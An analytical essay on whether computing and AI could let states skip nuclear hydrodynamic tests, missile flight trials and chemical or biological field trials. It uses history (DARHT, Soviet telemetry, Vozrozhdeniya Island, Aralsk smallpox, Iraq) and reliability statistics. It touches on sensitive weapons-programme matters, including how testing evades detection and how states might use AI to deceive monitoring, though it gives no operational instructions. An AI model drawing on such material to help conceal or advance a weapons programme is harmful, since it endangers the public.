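If computing could replace hydrodynamic tests, the American laboratories should be the first to give them up. They have the fastest machines, codes checked against more than a thousand nuclear explosions, and decades of earlier hydrodynamic data. Instead they are preparing to test more. *Upgrades underway* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Los Alamos runs six to eight major experiments a year at DARHT and that NNSA wants more than ten. The official in charge of expanding DARHT called it "the keystone facility in weapons certification". The laboratory stopped all experiments there from December 2025 to March 2026 for the first round of a refurbishment that will take several years. The Genesis Mission's plan to automate some of the work at DARHT would also help run experiments rather than replace them.

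Scorpius, the x-ray accelerator under construction in Nevada, will do a similar job for subcritical experiments. In 2023 Sandia National Laboratories' *Scorpius images to test nuclear stockpile simulations* put its cost at $1.8 billion and described its purpose as checking how closely simulations match real images. Although Britain and France also have large supercomputers, they share Epure, a flash x-ray facility in Burgundy, under a treaty they signed in 2010.

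Thirty years of growth in computing power have not removed the need for hydrodynamic tests. Better codes may even increase that need, because designers who can calculate finer details need finer measurements to check them.

But the American record is a poorer guide to whether a newcomer could manage without tests. The laboratories have to vouch for thousands of compact warheads with thin margins, and they are now developing new ones. A government that wanted only a few heavy bombs might accept much weaker evidence. The laboratories also have the resources to be thorough and do not need to hide their work. Even so, one test at DARHT in July 2025 took eight years to prepare because of the pandemic, staff changes, manufacturing problems and equipment failures.

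### Could a newcomer do with fewer?

Albright told Lipin that modelling would reduce the number of experiments Iran needed and give it more confidence in a device, though he could not say by how much. This is plausible, because a designer can reject bad ideas on a computer and use explosives to test only the best one. Gorwitz and colleagues describe a cycle in which experiments improve the codes and better codes suggest new experiments, so even on their account Iran would still have to test.

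Pakistan's two dozen or so cold tests give a rough idea of what a newcomer would lose by running fewer. If 24 identical tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If only six tests are run and all succeed, it could be as high as 39 per cent. The real loss may be smaller, because detailed measurements from one test can show whether a code is right, which a pass or fail result cannot. But a newcomer depends more on each test than Los Alamos does, because it has no archive of nuclear tests to check its codes against, and a simulation cannot show whether its workshops have made the parts properly.

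AI would not supply the measurements missing without hydrodynamic tests, but it could write and debug code and explain published physics to inexperienced staff. A project might then have fewer specialists for foreign agencies to notice.

Running fewer tests might also help secrecy less than it seems, because the test facilities themselves can attract suspicion. If each test independently had a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, cutting the number from 24 to six would lower the chance of outsiders noticing at least one from 71 per cent to 26 per cent. But at Parchin, suspicion fell on the chamber and the building, which a country needs for six tests as much as for 24. To avoid these traces altogether, the country would have to give up hydrodynamic tests and trust an implosion that nobody there had ever measured. South Africa could do without such tests because it had chosen the simpler gun-type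 bomb.

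## Could a missile be fielded without flight trials?

A country cannot hide the flight of a long-range missile the way it can hide a hydrodynamic test inside a building, because the missile lands hundreds or thousands of kilometres from its launch site. Flights are also expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that a missile like the US Army's new hypersonic weapon would cost about $41 million, so the missiles for 22 flights would cost about $900 million. A government that could replace flights with calculation would save money and reveal less.

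A state can field a missile after one test flight or none, and some have. It is harder to judge how much confidence a simulation can justify in place of the missing flights. Missile engineers can judge this better than warhead designers, because no general ban stops them from flying the finished missile and comparing the result with their predictions.

### What a flight gives away

Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a history published by the US National Security Agency, lists what American analysts wanted to know about Soviet missiles. They wanted to know the missiles' range, fuel, guidance, accuracy, lifting capacity and booster reliability, and the problems their designers were having, and they needed more than one sensor to learn all of this.

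Infrared satellites show when and where a missile took off and how long its engines burned. Analysts use radars on land and on ships to track its path, calculate its speed and range, and count the objects that separate from it. In the late 1960s the United States built a large station on Shemya Island, Alaska, to collect telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground. Soviet intercontinental missiles came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, within reach of the island. Aircraft and ships also collected telemetry. They had to be in position before a launch, so in 1964 the Pentagon set up a centre to alert them. That year the centre recorded 174 Soviet missile launches, including 48 of intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, according to The Space Review.

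Accuracy is harder for outside observers to judge. Radar can show where a warhead landed but not where it was aimed, so analysts need several flights to the same area to estimate the scatter.

Telemetry was the richest source because the missile's designers depended on it. They seldom recover much of a missile after a long flight, so they learn how its parts performed from the radio signal. An eavesdropper receives the same signal but lacks the key to which channel carries which measurement. *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret 1964 CIA article by Brandwein, explains how analysts used physics to work out the key.

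They looked first for acceleration. A rocket with constant thrust gets lighter as it burns fuel, so it accelerates faster and faster along a curve with a known shape:

a × (K₁ − t) = K₂

Here a is the acceleration, t is the time, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. K₁ is the time at which the rocket would weigh nothing if it kept burning fuel at the same rate. In Brandwein's example, the first stage shuts down at 100 seconds, the second ignites at 105 and shuts down at 250, and the acceleration curve would reach infinity at 308, which is K₁. The second stage therefore burns for 145 seconds, and what remains, including the payload, weighs as much as the fuel it would burn in another 58 seconds. That is 58/145, or 40 per cent, of the weight of the fuel the stage has burned. This sets an upper limit on the payload relative to that fuel, even before anyone knows the missile's size.

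Other channels helped to determine the missile's size. Liquid fuel sloshes at a rate that depends on the acceleration and the width of the tank, so a slow ripple in the fuel gauge readings could reveal the missile's diameter. How fast the two tanks emptied showed the proportions of the mixture, which narrowed down the possible fuels. Brandwein warned that errors accumulate just as discoveries do, because each conclusion depends on the one before.

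### The quarrel over encrypted telemetry

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encode some of the 40 to 60 channels of telemetry, or flight data, that its test missiles transmitted. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States needed the telemetry to check Soviet compliance. But the American ability to intercept the signals was so secret that for several years US negotiators could not say the word "telemetry". A Soviet negotiator finally used it, according to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

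Robinson reported in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* that Soviet engineers were also developing a recorder that would travel on the missile and drop its tapes by parachute, so the data would not have to be broadcast at all. The Americans thought Moscow would refuse a complete ban on encrypting telemetry, so they did not ask for one. The treaty of June 1979, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let each side encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification".

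The SALT II treaty barred each side from encrypting missile-test telemetry when doing so impeded verification, but officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations conceded that deciding when it did was a matter of judgement. The Senate never ratified the treaty, although both countries said they would respect its limits. Around 1981 the Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much more of its telemetry.

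The dispute over the SS-25 missile showed how much could depend on the missing data. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance. Moscow said the SS-25 was an improved version of a 1960s missile, which the treaty permitted if measurements such as length and throw-weight had changed by no more than 5 per cent. (Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.) Washington calculated that the throw-weight had risen by 50 per cent. The Soviet chief of staff replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. American officials said encryption was heaviest on this missile. In 1986 President Reagan cited both the SS-25 and the encryption when he announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's limits.

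The START treaty of 1991 largely settled the matter by requiring each side to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted, with few exceptions, and to give the other side the tapes within 50 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the tester also had to describe the data format, supply an acceleration profile for every stage, and state when the warheads separated. Analysts no longer had to guess which channel was which. One exception covered re-entry, when hot gas around a warhead blocks radio signals and the data have to be recorded on board. Even then, the tester had to hand over any tapes it recovered.

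### What ended in February 2026

The next treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and required much less. The two sides could exchange telemetry on up to five flights a year but in practice exchanged it on one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021). They did not need the data to check the treaty's limits, which applied to numbers of launchers and warheads. The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, also excluded measurements from the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on the way down.

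Russia stopped the exchanges in early 2023, when it suspended its participation, and the United States followed. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended the legal basis for demanding that the exchanges resume, along with inspections and the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe a separate 1988 agreement to announce long-range missile launches in advance.

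The United States can still monitor other countries' missiles with its own sensors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials used such sensors, without inspections, to judge that Russia might briefly have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads in 2024. But most countries apparently encrypt their telemetry now, according to the National Security Archive (2020), which hides readings from inside a missile, such as engine pressures. The missile's path and the heat of its exhaust remain visible.

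### How many flights are enough?

Suppose a missile has a 90 per cent chance of working each time. The chance that 22 flights in a row all succeed is

0.9²² = 0.098

A missile that is 90 per cent reliable has a just under 10 per cent chance of flying 22 times without a failure, and a less reliable missile has a smaller chance. A country that flies 22 missiles without a failure can therefore be 90 per cent confident that their reliability is at least 90 per cent. The general formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln R, where n is the number of flights needed without a failure, C the confidence and R the reliability (Jose, 2023). The number of flights needed rises quickly with the required reliability, and even one failure raises it sharply.

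| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Flights if none fails | Flights if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11 | 18 |
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 |

These figures assume that every flight uses the same design under conditions typical of war. Development flights rarely do, because engineers change the missile after each one. SALT II let a new missile's main dimensions change until its 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. The negotiators evidently thought a programme of about 25 flights was normal.

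The formula also treats each flight as only a pass or fail. Detailed measurements often let engineers discover that a model is wrong after far fewer flights than the formula requires, as they do in hydrodynamic tests.

### Letting a simulation count as flights

Bayesian statistics offers a way to need fewer flights. The analyst starts with a prior, a curve that shows how likely each possible reliability seemed before the first flight, and updates it after every result. A convenient family of priors is called Beta(a, 1). The larger a is, the more the prior favours high reliability. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the reliability is below 90 per cent is

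0.9ᵃ⁺ⁿ

This falls below 10 per cent when a + n reaches 22. An analyst who considers every reliability equally likely uses a = 1, the uniform prior, and needs 21 successes. If simulations justify a = 16, six successes are enough.

The difference is that the analyst has credited the simulation with 15 successful flights that never took place. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, describes the simulation's contribution as an effective number of tests. An analyst who does not trust the simulation at all sets this number to zero. The review also reports that studies choose their priors inconsistently, and one it cites used Beta(3, 1). *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. In plain pass-or-fail tests, 14 successes without a failure give only 77 per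 cent confidence in that reliability, so the rest has to come from other assumptions.

If the simulation deserves no credit, the probability that the missile is at least 90 per cent reliable is the figure in the last column below, calculated from the uniform prior and the real flights alone.

| Prior | Flights credited to the simulation | Real flights needed | True confidence if the simulation deserved no credit |
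| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 21 | 90% |
| Beta(3, 1) | 2 | 19 | 88% |
| Beta(8, 1) | 7 | 14 | 79% |
| Beta(16, 1) | 15 | 6 | 52% |
| Beta(22, 1) | 21 | 0 | 10% |

The simulation may deserve no credit even if it has run a million times without a failure. Each real flight can expose a fault that nobody thought of, but simulated flights all use the same equations. If the model wrongly assumes that the heat shield stays in one piece, all million runs repeat that mistake. Once that assumption proves false, the simulation can no longer replace any real flights, and the missile needs all 21.

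A mistake of this kind also affects every design approved using the same model. If a country built two types of missile as insurance against a bad design, both would have the same defect. If the mistake left each design only 80 per cent reliable, any one of them would still have a 26 per cent chance of passing a six-flight trial, compared with 0.7 per cent for a trial of 22 flights.

Engineers can justify replacing some flights with a model by using it to predict real flights and comparing the results. This works best for a modest change to a missile that has flown many times, because the model has already been tested against unexpected results. It works worst for a country's first missile, where saving flights would help most. The flights also have to be demanding. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that if software passes every supposedly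 difficult test, the tests may not have been difficult. The same applies to missiles. When engineers launch their own carefully prepared missile in good weather, the result is little evidence of how one would perform after soldiers had kept it in a tunnel for ten years.

### Missiles fielded after few flights

North Korea flew its Nodong missile, which can reach Japan, once in May 1993 and put it into service within a few years. The country did not fly another Nodong from its own territory until 2006. Iran and Pakistan bought the technology and flew their own versions of the missile in 1998, so North Korea may have learned from its customers' tests. Iran's version, the Shahab-3, officially entered service in 2003 after fewer than a dozen known flights, several of which failed.

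In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former and future defence secretary, argued that new missile powers could skip much of the testing that the United States and the Soviet Union had done if they cared less about accuracy, reliability and safety. American intelligence had assumed that they would test as thoroughly as the superpowers had. The commission warned that North Korea or Iran might threaten American territory within about five years of deciding to, and that Washington might not know when they had decided. Six weeks later North Korea launched a rocket over Japan with a third stage that American analysts had not known about, though that stage failed.

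The commission was right that a state could field missiles after very few flights, but it was less useful as a guide to timing. North Korea did not fly an intercontinental missile until July 2017, and American defence intelligence said in 2025 that Iran could have a usable one by 2035 if it chose to build it. Kim Jong Un declared his nuclear force complete after three intercontinental flights in 2017. The three missiles were not identical, but even if they had been, three successes would show with 90 per cent confidence only that their reliability was at least 46 per cent. The missiles also flew on steep paths that ended in the sea near Japan, so their re-entry vehicles were not tested on the long, shallow descent of a real attack.

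The Musudan, another North Korean missile, is the best example of the risk of skipping flight trials. South Korean officials believed that North Korea had deployed it by about 2007, although nobody had seen it fly there. When North Korea finally launched eight of them in 2016, seven failed. Deploying it without flight trials had seemed a reasonable gamble because its design came from a Soviet submarine missile that had flown many times.

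Those results also show how long a bad prior can distort an estimate. After the Musudan's one success and seven failures, an analyst who had started with the Beta(16, 1) prior would still have estimated its reliability at 68 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under a uniform prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that a more cautious prior, limited to assumptions the evidence can support, requires roughly ten times as many tests as an ordinary Beta prior for software that has failed a few times.

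Russia reduced testing of the Bulava, a submarine-launched missile, by skipping the usual series of launches from a stand on land. Most of its first dozen or so flights, up to the end of 2009, failed completely or in part. Critics blamed the decision to skip the land launches, while the chief designer, Yuri Solomonov, blamed defective parts and poor quality control. If Solomonov was right, better simulation would not have helped much, because a simulation models the missile as designed, without manufacturing defects.

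Some short-range missiles have in effect been tested in war. Russia began firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine in late 2023. Ukrainian prosecutors examined the debris of 21 of the first 50 or so and told Reuters that about half had gone off course and exploded in the air. A year later, Ukrainian officials said the missiles were landing within 50 to 100 metres of their targets, whereas earlier ones had missed by one to three kilometres. North Korea had often flown this family of missiles before exporting it, yet use in battle still seems to have led to large improvements.

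China has begun to test its long-range missiles more openly. For decades it tested them almost entirely within its own borders, which limited how far they could fly. On 6 July 2026 one of its nuclear-powered submarines fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, and the navy said that it landed in the intended area, according to The Jakarta Post's *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, counts this as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. ABC News' *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026) notes that Beijing called the launch part of annual exercises, which suggests that more will follow. The launch had political purposes, but a long ocean flight also tests the submarine, the crew and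 the re-entry vehicle together. China seems to want that evidence even though it has some of the world's best computers.

### What digital engineering delivered

The US Air Force has made the boldest promises about replacing trials. In 2020 its acquisition chief, Will Roper, argued that engineers could design, assemble and test a weapon on a computer before building it, an approach called digital engineering. The main example was the T-7, a training jet that Boeing had taken from first concept to first flight in three years. The Air Force briefly added an "e" to the jet's name to show that it was digitally engineered.

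The jet then ran into ordinary development problems. Engineers had to correct a tendency to rock from side to side when the nose was high, and tests showed that the ejection seat could injure lighter pilots. The date for entering service slipped from 2024 to 2027. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that digital engineering had been "over-hyped" and put the saving in time and cost at around 20 per cent. That saving is still worthwhile, but the T-7 is a conventional aircraft flying at ordinary speeds, for which the models should be most reliable.

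Sentinel, the new intercontinental missile, was another digital-engineering project. In 2024 the Pentagon put its cost at $141 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from silos, cables and launch centres rather than the missile. GAO reported in 2025 that the first flight had slipped by more than four years, to March 2028. Planning was the main failure, so the case provides little evidence about whether the missile's aerodynamic models are accurate, but it does show that a detailed model of a missile can leave out most of what makes a missile force expensive.

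The F-35 fighter provides the best evidence that simulation can replace some flight trials. Its final trials required missions against dense modern air defences, which no American test range could reproduce. Pilots flew those missions in a simulator in Maryland, completing 64 of them in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production six months later. The simulator also kept the aircraft's electronic tactics hidden from foreign listeners. But it was years late, largely because its builders had to show that it matched the real aircraft. They could do that only because they had data from the many thousands of hours that F-35s had already flown.

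### Hypersonic weapons

A hypersonic glider has no such body of data. It flies at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvres inside the atmosphere, where the air around it becomes hot enough to change chemically. Wind tunnels can reproduce some of these conditions, but usually only briefly or at a small scale.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, flew a glider called HTV-2 in 2010 and lost it after nine minutes because it swung from side to side more than engineers had predicted. Engineers used the data to correct their models and the flight plan. The second flight, in 2011, exposed an unrelated error in the models. The glider flew stably for about three minutes and then went out of control. Investigators concluded that much larger pieces of its skin had peeled away than expected, creating shock waves that rolled it over.

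Many later failures were much simpler. In 2021 the Air Force tried three times to launch a hypersonic missile called ARRW from a bomber. Twice the missile never left the wing, and once it dropped but its engine did not light. The Army's Dark Eagle failed its first full flight test in 2022, and problems with the launching equipment stopped further attempts in 2023. It then succeeded twice in 2024. Even a perfect simulation of the airflow would have predicted none of these faults. The Pentagon's test office wrote in early 2025 that it still did not have enough data to judge how effective Dark Eagle would be.

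### Faster airflow models, fewer people to check them

AI is improving the part of the problem that engineers already simulate well. In 2025 researchers at the Austrian company Emmi AI trained a surrogate model on a public collection of about 500 detailed airflow simulations of cars. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor. For versions of the car not used in training, the model predicted drag and lift in seconds rather than days, and its results almost exactly matched the full simulation. But all the cars were variations on one shape, and a similar model of a glider would have repeated the original code's error of predicting that HTV-2's skin would stay on.

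Missile designers can correct such errors through flight tests. Each flight supplies telemetry for retraining the model, so a country that tests openly could use AI to learn more from every launch. It may then need fewer flights for each new design, though Sandia's plans for Aires Tide suggest that cheaper vehicles may lead to more flights.

Somebody also has to decide how many flights a simulation should count for. In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has checked such judgements since the 1980s. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 government staff to 46 and to end its contractor support, saying that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests. But a programme manager who is behind schedule has a strong incentive to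 choose the Beta(16, 1) prior, which counts the simulation as 15 flights, and the office now has about half as many staff to question that choice.

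## Could chemical and biological agents be developed without field trials?

Field trials of chemical and biological weapons are harder to detect than long-range missile flights, which satellites and radars easily detect. A trial may last only a few hours on a remote range, and outsiders may see only the range itself. Past state programmes ran such trials because laboratory results did not predict how an agent would perform outdoors, where the weather changes and living agents may not survive. Commanders also wanted to know how the weapon might affect their own troops.

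Field trials would give excellent warning of a weapons programme if states needed them and outsiders could recognise them. History suggests that armies needed the trials but that outsiders seldom recognised them.

### The island in the Aral Sea

The Soviet Union tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniya ("Rebirth") Island, now divided between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Soviet scientists worked there in 1936 and 1937, returned in the early 1950s and stayed until 1992. After the range reopened, it was, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the country's only open-air site for realistic trials of this kind, so foreign agencies had just one place to watch.

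American intelligence suspected the island as early as 1951, when Walter Hirsch, a former German intelligence officer, named it in a report based on wartime German files. Those files drew heavily on interviews with Soviet prisoners. *The Enigma of Soviet BW* (biological warfare), by the CIA analysts Lexow and Hoptman, describes the search that followed. Analysts studied everything they could find about the Aral Sea, from fishing to geology, but learned almost nothing about the island. In 1957, high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings, barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled compound that looked like a laboratory, and roads leading to five possible test sites.

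The analysts thought of biological weapons at once, because they already suspected the island. But three things did not fit that explanation: the instrument grids were small and unlike those at other proving grounds, there was no proper airstrip, and people seemed to be living on a smaller island directly downwind. The analysts also considered and rejected other explanations, including a prison, a fish-processing plant and a secret police school. They were sure only that the site was military.

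After a second set of photographs in 1959 did not help, Lexow and Hoptman wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of an offensive Soviet programme. They thought an advanced programme should have come to light by then, as Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons had. Analysts began to assume that Soviet activity was limited, which was a serious mistake because a very secret programme can be large and still leave little evidence.

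Later photographs weakened some of the objections. The CIA's *Recent Changes on Vozrozhdeniya and Konstantin Islands, USSR* (1964) lists a large new grid, a new test site near a runway, heavily used roads, and dark stains in the animal pens beside the laboratory. But Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, reviewed American assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and concluded that the agencies still had no firm evidence.

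The information eventually came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, told British intelligence in 1989 about work on smallpox. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, defected to the United States in 1992. By then American agencies had been photographing the island for 35 years. Tucker and Zilinskas estimate that Soviet military scientists may have worked on smallpox as a weapon for 20 to 40 years without foreign agencies noticing. Most public knowledge of the programme still comes from people who worked in its civilian branch, because the official documents are secret.

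### The smallpox outbreak at Aralsk

Outsiders may also learn of a trial when it goes wrong, and one on the island may have gone wrong in 1971. That year ten people in Aralsk, a port on the northern shore of the Aral Sea, caught smallpox, and three of them died. The Soviet Union had reported no smallpox for ten years. Health officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in about two weeks and stopped almost all traffic into and out of the town. They did not inform the World Health Organization, although international rules required it.

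Tucker and Zilinskas found no sign that American intelligence noticed the outbreak. It became public thirty years later, in November 2001, when Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, told a Moscow newspaper that a weapons test had caused it. At about the same time, a Kazakh scientist, Bakyt Atshabar, gave the secret medical report to an American research centre.

The first patient was a fisheries scientist who had just spent several weeks on a research ship. The official investigators concluded that she had caught smallpox at one of the ports the ship visited. But when Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia, telephoned her in 2002, she said she had never left the ship. The ship had passed near Vozrozhdeniya Island at about the right time to explain her illness, so Zelicoff concluded that a weapons trial had infected her.

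Other specialists disagreed about this in commentaries that Tucker and Zilinskas collected. Sergei Popov, who had spent more than 16 years in the Soviet programme, wrote that a smallpox weapon was tested on the island in the early 1970s. He presumably learned this from colleagues, because the organisation he worked for did not yet exist in 1971. Jack Woodall, a specialist in emerging diseases, thought the evidence was not enough to tell whether the cause was a trial or a natural infection. Smallpox was spreading from Afghanistan through the region, and Soviet officials routinely hid epidemics, so their silence proved little. He doubted that the virus could have reached the ship from the island, and he distrusted Burgasov, who had spread a false explanation of another outbreak.

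D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, at first objected that the scientist might have caught the disease naturally in a port (Los Angeles Times, 2002). In his written commentary, he accepted that a trial could have been the source and instead criticized Zelicoff's further claim that the strain was unusually dangerous.

The island seems the more likely source, because the official account is true only if the patient forgot three visits ashore. But a memory from thirty years earlier is weak evidence. Woodall suggested looking for the ship's log, wind records and preserved samples of the virus. Even if foreign agencies had heard of the outbreak in 1971, they could have attributed it to the natural smallpox in Afghanistan.

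The causes of animal deaths near the range are just as unclear. Atshabar blames the trials for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope in 1984 and 1989, which Soviet officials attributed to a common bacterial disease. He may be right, but about 200,000 saiga died in Kazakhstan in 2015, long after the range had closed, and researchers traced those deaths to a natural infection.

### Dead sheep in Utah

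In the United States, a trial that went wrong became news within a week. On 13 March 1968, the Army carried out three open-air operations with nerve agent at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, one of them involving a fighter aircraft. The next day, state officials and veterinarians went to Skull Valley, just outside the range, after reports of thousands of dead sheep. The public began to hear about the incident on 19 March, according to the Modern War Institute (2018). Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway* puts the number of dead sheep at 6,400, though some accounts give 7,000.

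The Army insisted its nerve agent was not to blame. In April the Pentagon conceded that the evidence pointed to the Army's involvement, but said too many questions remained for it to be certain. In an internal report, the Army called the evidence "incontrovertible", but the public did not see the report until the Salt Lake Tribune obtained a copy two decades later, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024). The outcry in 1968 led Congress to restrict open-air trials of nerve agents. Axios also credits it with President Nixon's decision the following year to give up biological weapons, though he had other reasons too.

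Americans already knew that their country was developing chemical and biological weapons, so the sheep deaths revealed only a single trial. That trial came to light quickly because ranchers were free to complain and newspapers were free to report it, freedoms that the people of Aralsk did not have.

### Iraq's trials

Iraq began field trials of biological weapons in early 1988, according to the United Nations (2005). UN inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, and for four years Iraq told them it had done only limited research. The inspectors concluded, mainly from imports that Iraq could not account for, that the programme was much larger. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but still denied having made weapons.

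On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraqi officials told the inspectors that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that the officials blamed Kamel for hiding this. The inspectors also obtained a large cache of documents and used them to make Iraq admit that its work on the nerve agent VX had been more advanced than it had claimed.

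The inspectors therefore reconstructed the biological trials years later. Imports had made them suspicious, and a defection forced the Iraqi government to talk. Iraq's chemical weapons became known sooner because Iraq used them. In March 1984, during the Iran–Iraq war, UN specialists who had examined Iranian casualties confirmed chemical attacks.

### Were field trials the clearest warning?

Foreign governments learned far more about the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes, and about some Soviet chemical weapons, from people than from trials. In 1991 and 1992, for example, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov told Russian newspapers about secret work on a new family of nerve agents.

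An accident at a production site also gave outsiders a clue to the Soviet biological programme ten years before Pasechnik spoke to British intelligence. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. A Russian-language magazine reported an explosion there that November, and Western agencies took up the story, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

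These cases may make field trials look less useful as a warning than they were, because governments can keep successful detections secret. For a time, the 1957 photographs did strengthen a suspicion that turned out to be right. Analysts also know more now about what a biological test range looks like, so they would probably recognise a similar one sooner.

But the analysts in 1957 had already found the buildings and could not tell what they were for, so AI software that finds more unusual buildings in satellite images would not have solved their problem. Recognition remains difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a June 2025 roundtable pointed to bottlenecks in how people understand and identify threats that combine AI and biology.

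### Two views of what AI changes

Some specialists expect design software and automated laboratories to move much of the work of developing an agent indoors, where satellites cannot see it. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a moderate version of this view, concluding that AI might not transform the risk but could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Tacit knowledge is unwritten skill, and the need for it also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

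Roger Brent, an academic, and T. Greg McKelvey Jr. and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND go further. They accept that some groups still lack access to the right laboratories, but write that "those barriers are falling apart". Hiebert quotes this passage in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*

AI might also help a state hide what it is doing. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance. In a two-part article for the US National Defense University, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, first considered how AI could help to monitor compliance. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, then warned that states could use AI to predict what monitoring systems would detect, and so deceive them.

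Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, is the best-known critic of the idea that new technology removes the need for skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that people have made similar predictions about each new biological technology since the 1980s. She argues that those making the predictions look mainly at the design of an agent and neglect the later stages, each of which requires different skills and can ruin earlier work.

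Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which still took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the instructions to the new site took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon still differed from the original.

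An AI system that writes instructions would give a newcomer more of the written guidance that Stepnogorsk already had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice cannot tell when the instructions are wrong, and that experts would still have to check them in a laboratory. Teams hold some of the necessary knowledge collectively and lose it when they break up. Such knowledge is especially hard to build in secret programmes, because measures to avoid detection also hinder learning.

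Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that instructions alone were not enough in the Soviet era. It is weaker evidence about automated laboratories, because a machine that repeats a procedure exactly leaves less for its operator to learn. But someone would still have to adapt the procedure to the site, and adapting it caused much of the delay at Stepnogorsk.

Tests of AI have not settled the argument. Hiebert reports that a team assembled by OpenAI found GPT-4 gave people only a marginal advantage over internet searches, but that model dates from 2023 and is far weaker than today's. Brent and McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper that the models then available already increased the risk. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants assessments to be based on what scientists using AI achieve in real laboratories, which would be better evidence than a model's score on written questions.

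The dispute is mostly about making an agent, which comes before field trials. Even if AI and automation did all the indoor work well, a state would still not know how the weapon performed outdoors. A model trained on laboratory results or simulations inherits their errors, as surrogate models do in nuclear work, and earlier programmes found they could not rely on laboratory results. AI is therefore more likely to reduce the number of trials than to eliminate them, at least for a state that wants a dependable weapon.

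A state with results from decades of past field trials could probably give up new ones most easily. Russia may still have the Soviet results, and Zilinskas notes that Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

### Military and terrorist standards of proof

An army needs a weapon that works on command, in any weather, without harming its own side. As with missiles, showing 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence would take 22 successful trials in a row. The true number could be much higher, because results in one kind of weather may not hold in another. Four successes in a row are enough to show with the same confidence that a weapon works at least half the time, and a group willing to use an unproven weapon needs no trials.

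States also differ in how much proof they require. The Soviet Union used its test range for about four decades after reopening it. Iraq filled its biological bombs and warheads just before the 1991 war, about three years after its first trials. It may have wanted them mainly as a deterrent or a last resort, and a government can accept more doubt about weapons meant for those purposes, as in South Africa's nuclear strategy. Iraq never used them, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

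Terrorists have usually failed well before reliability became the main problem. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy finds that terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

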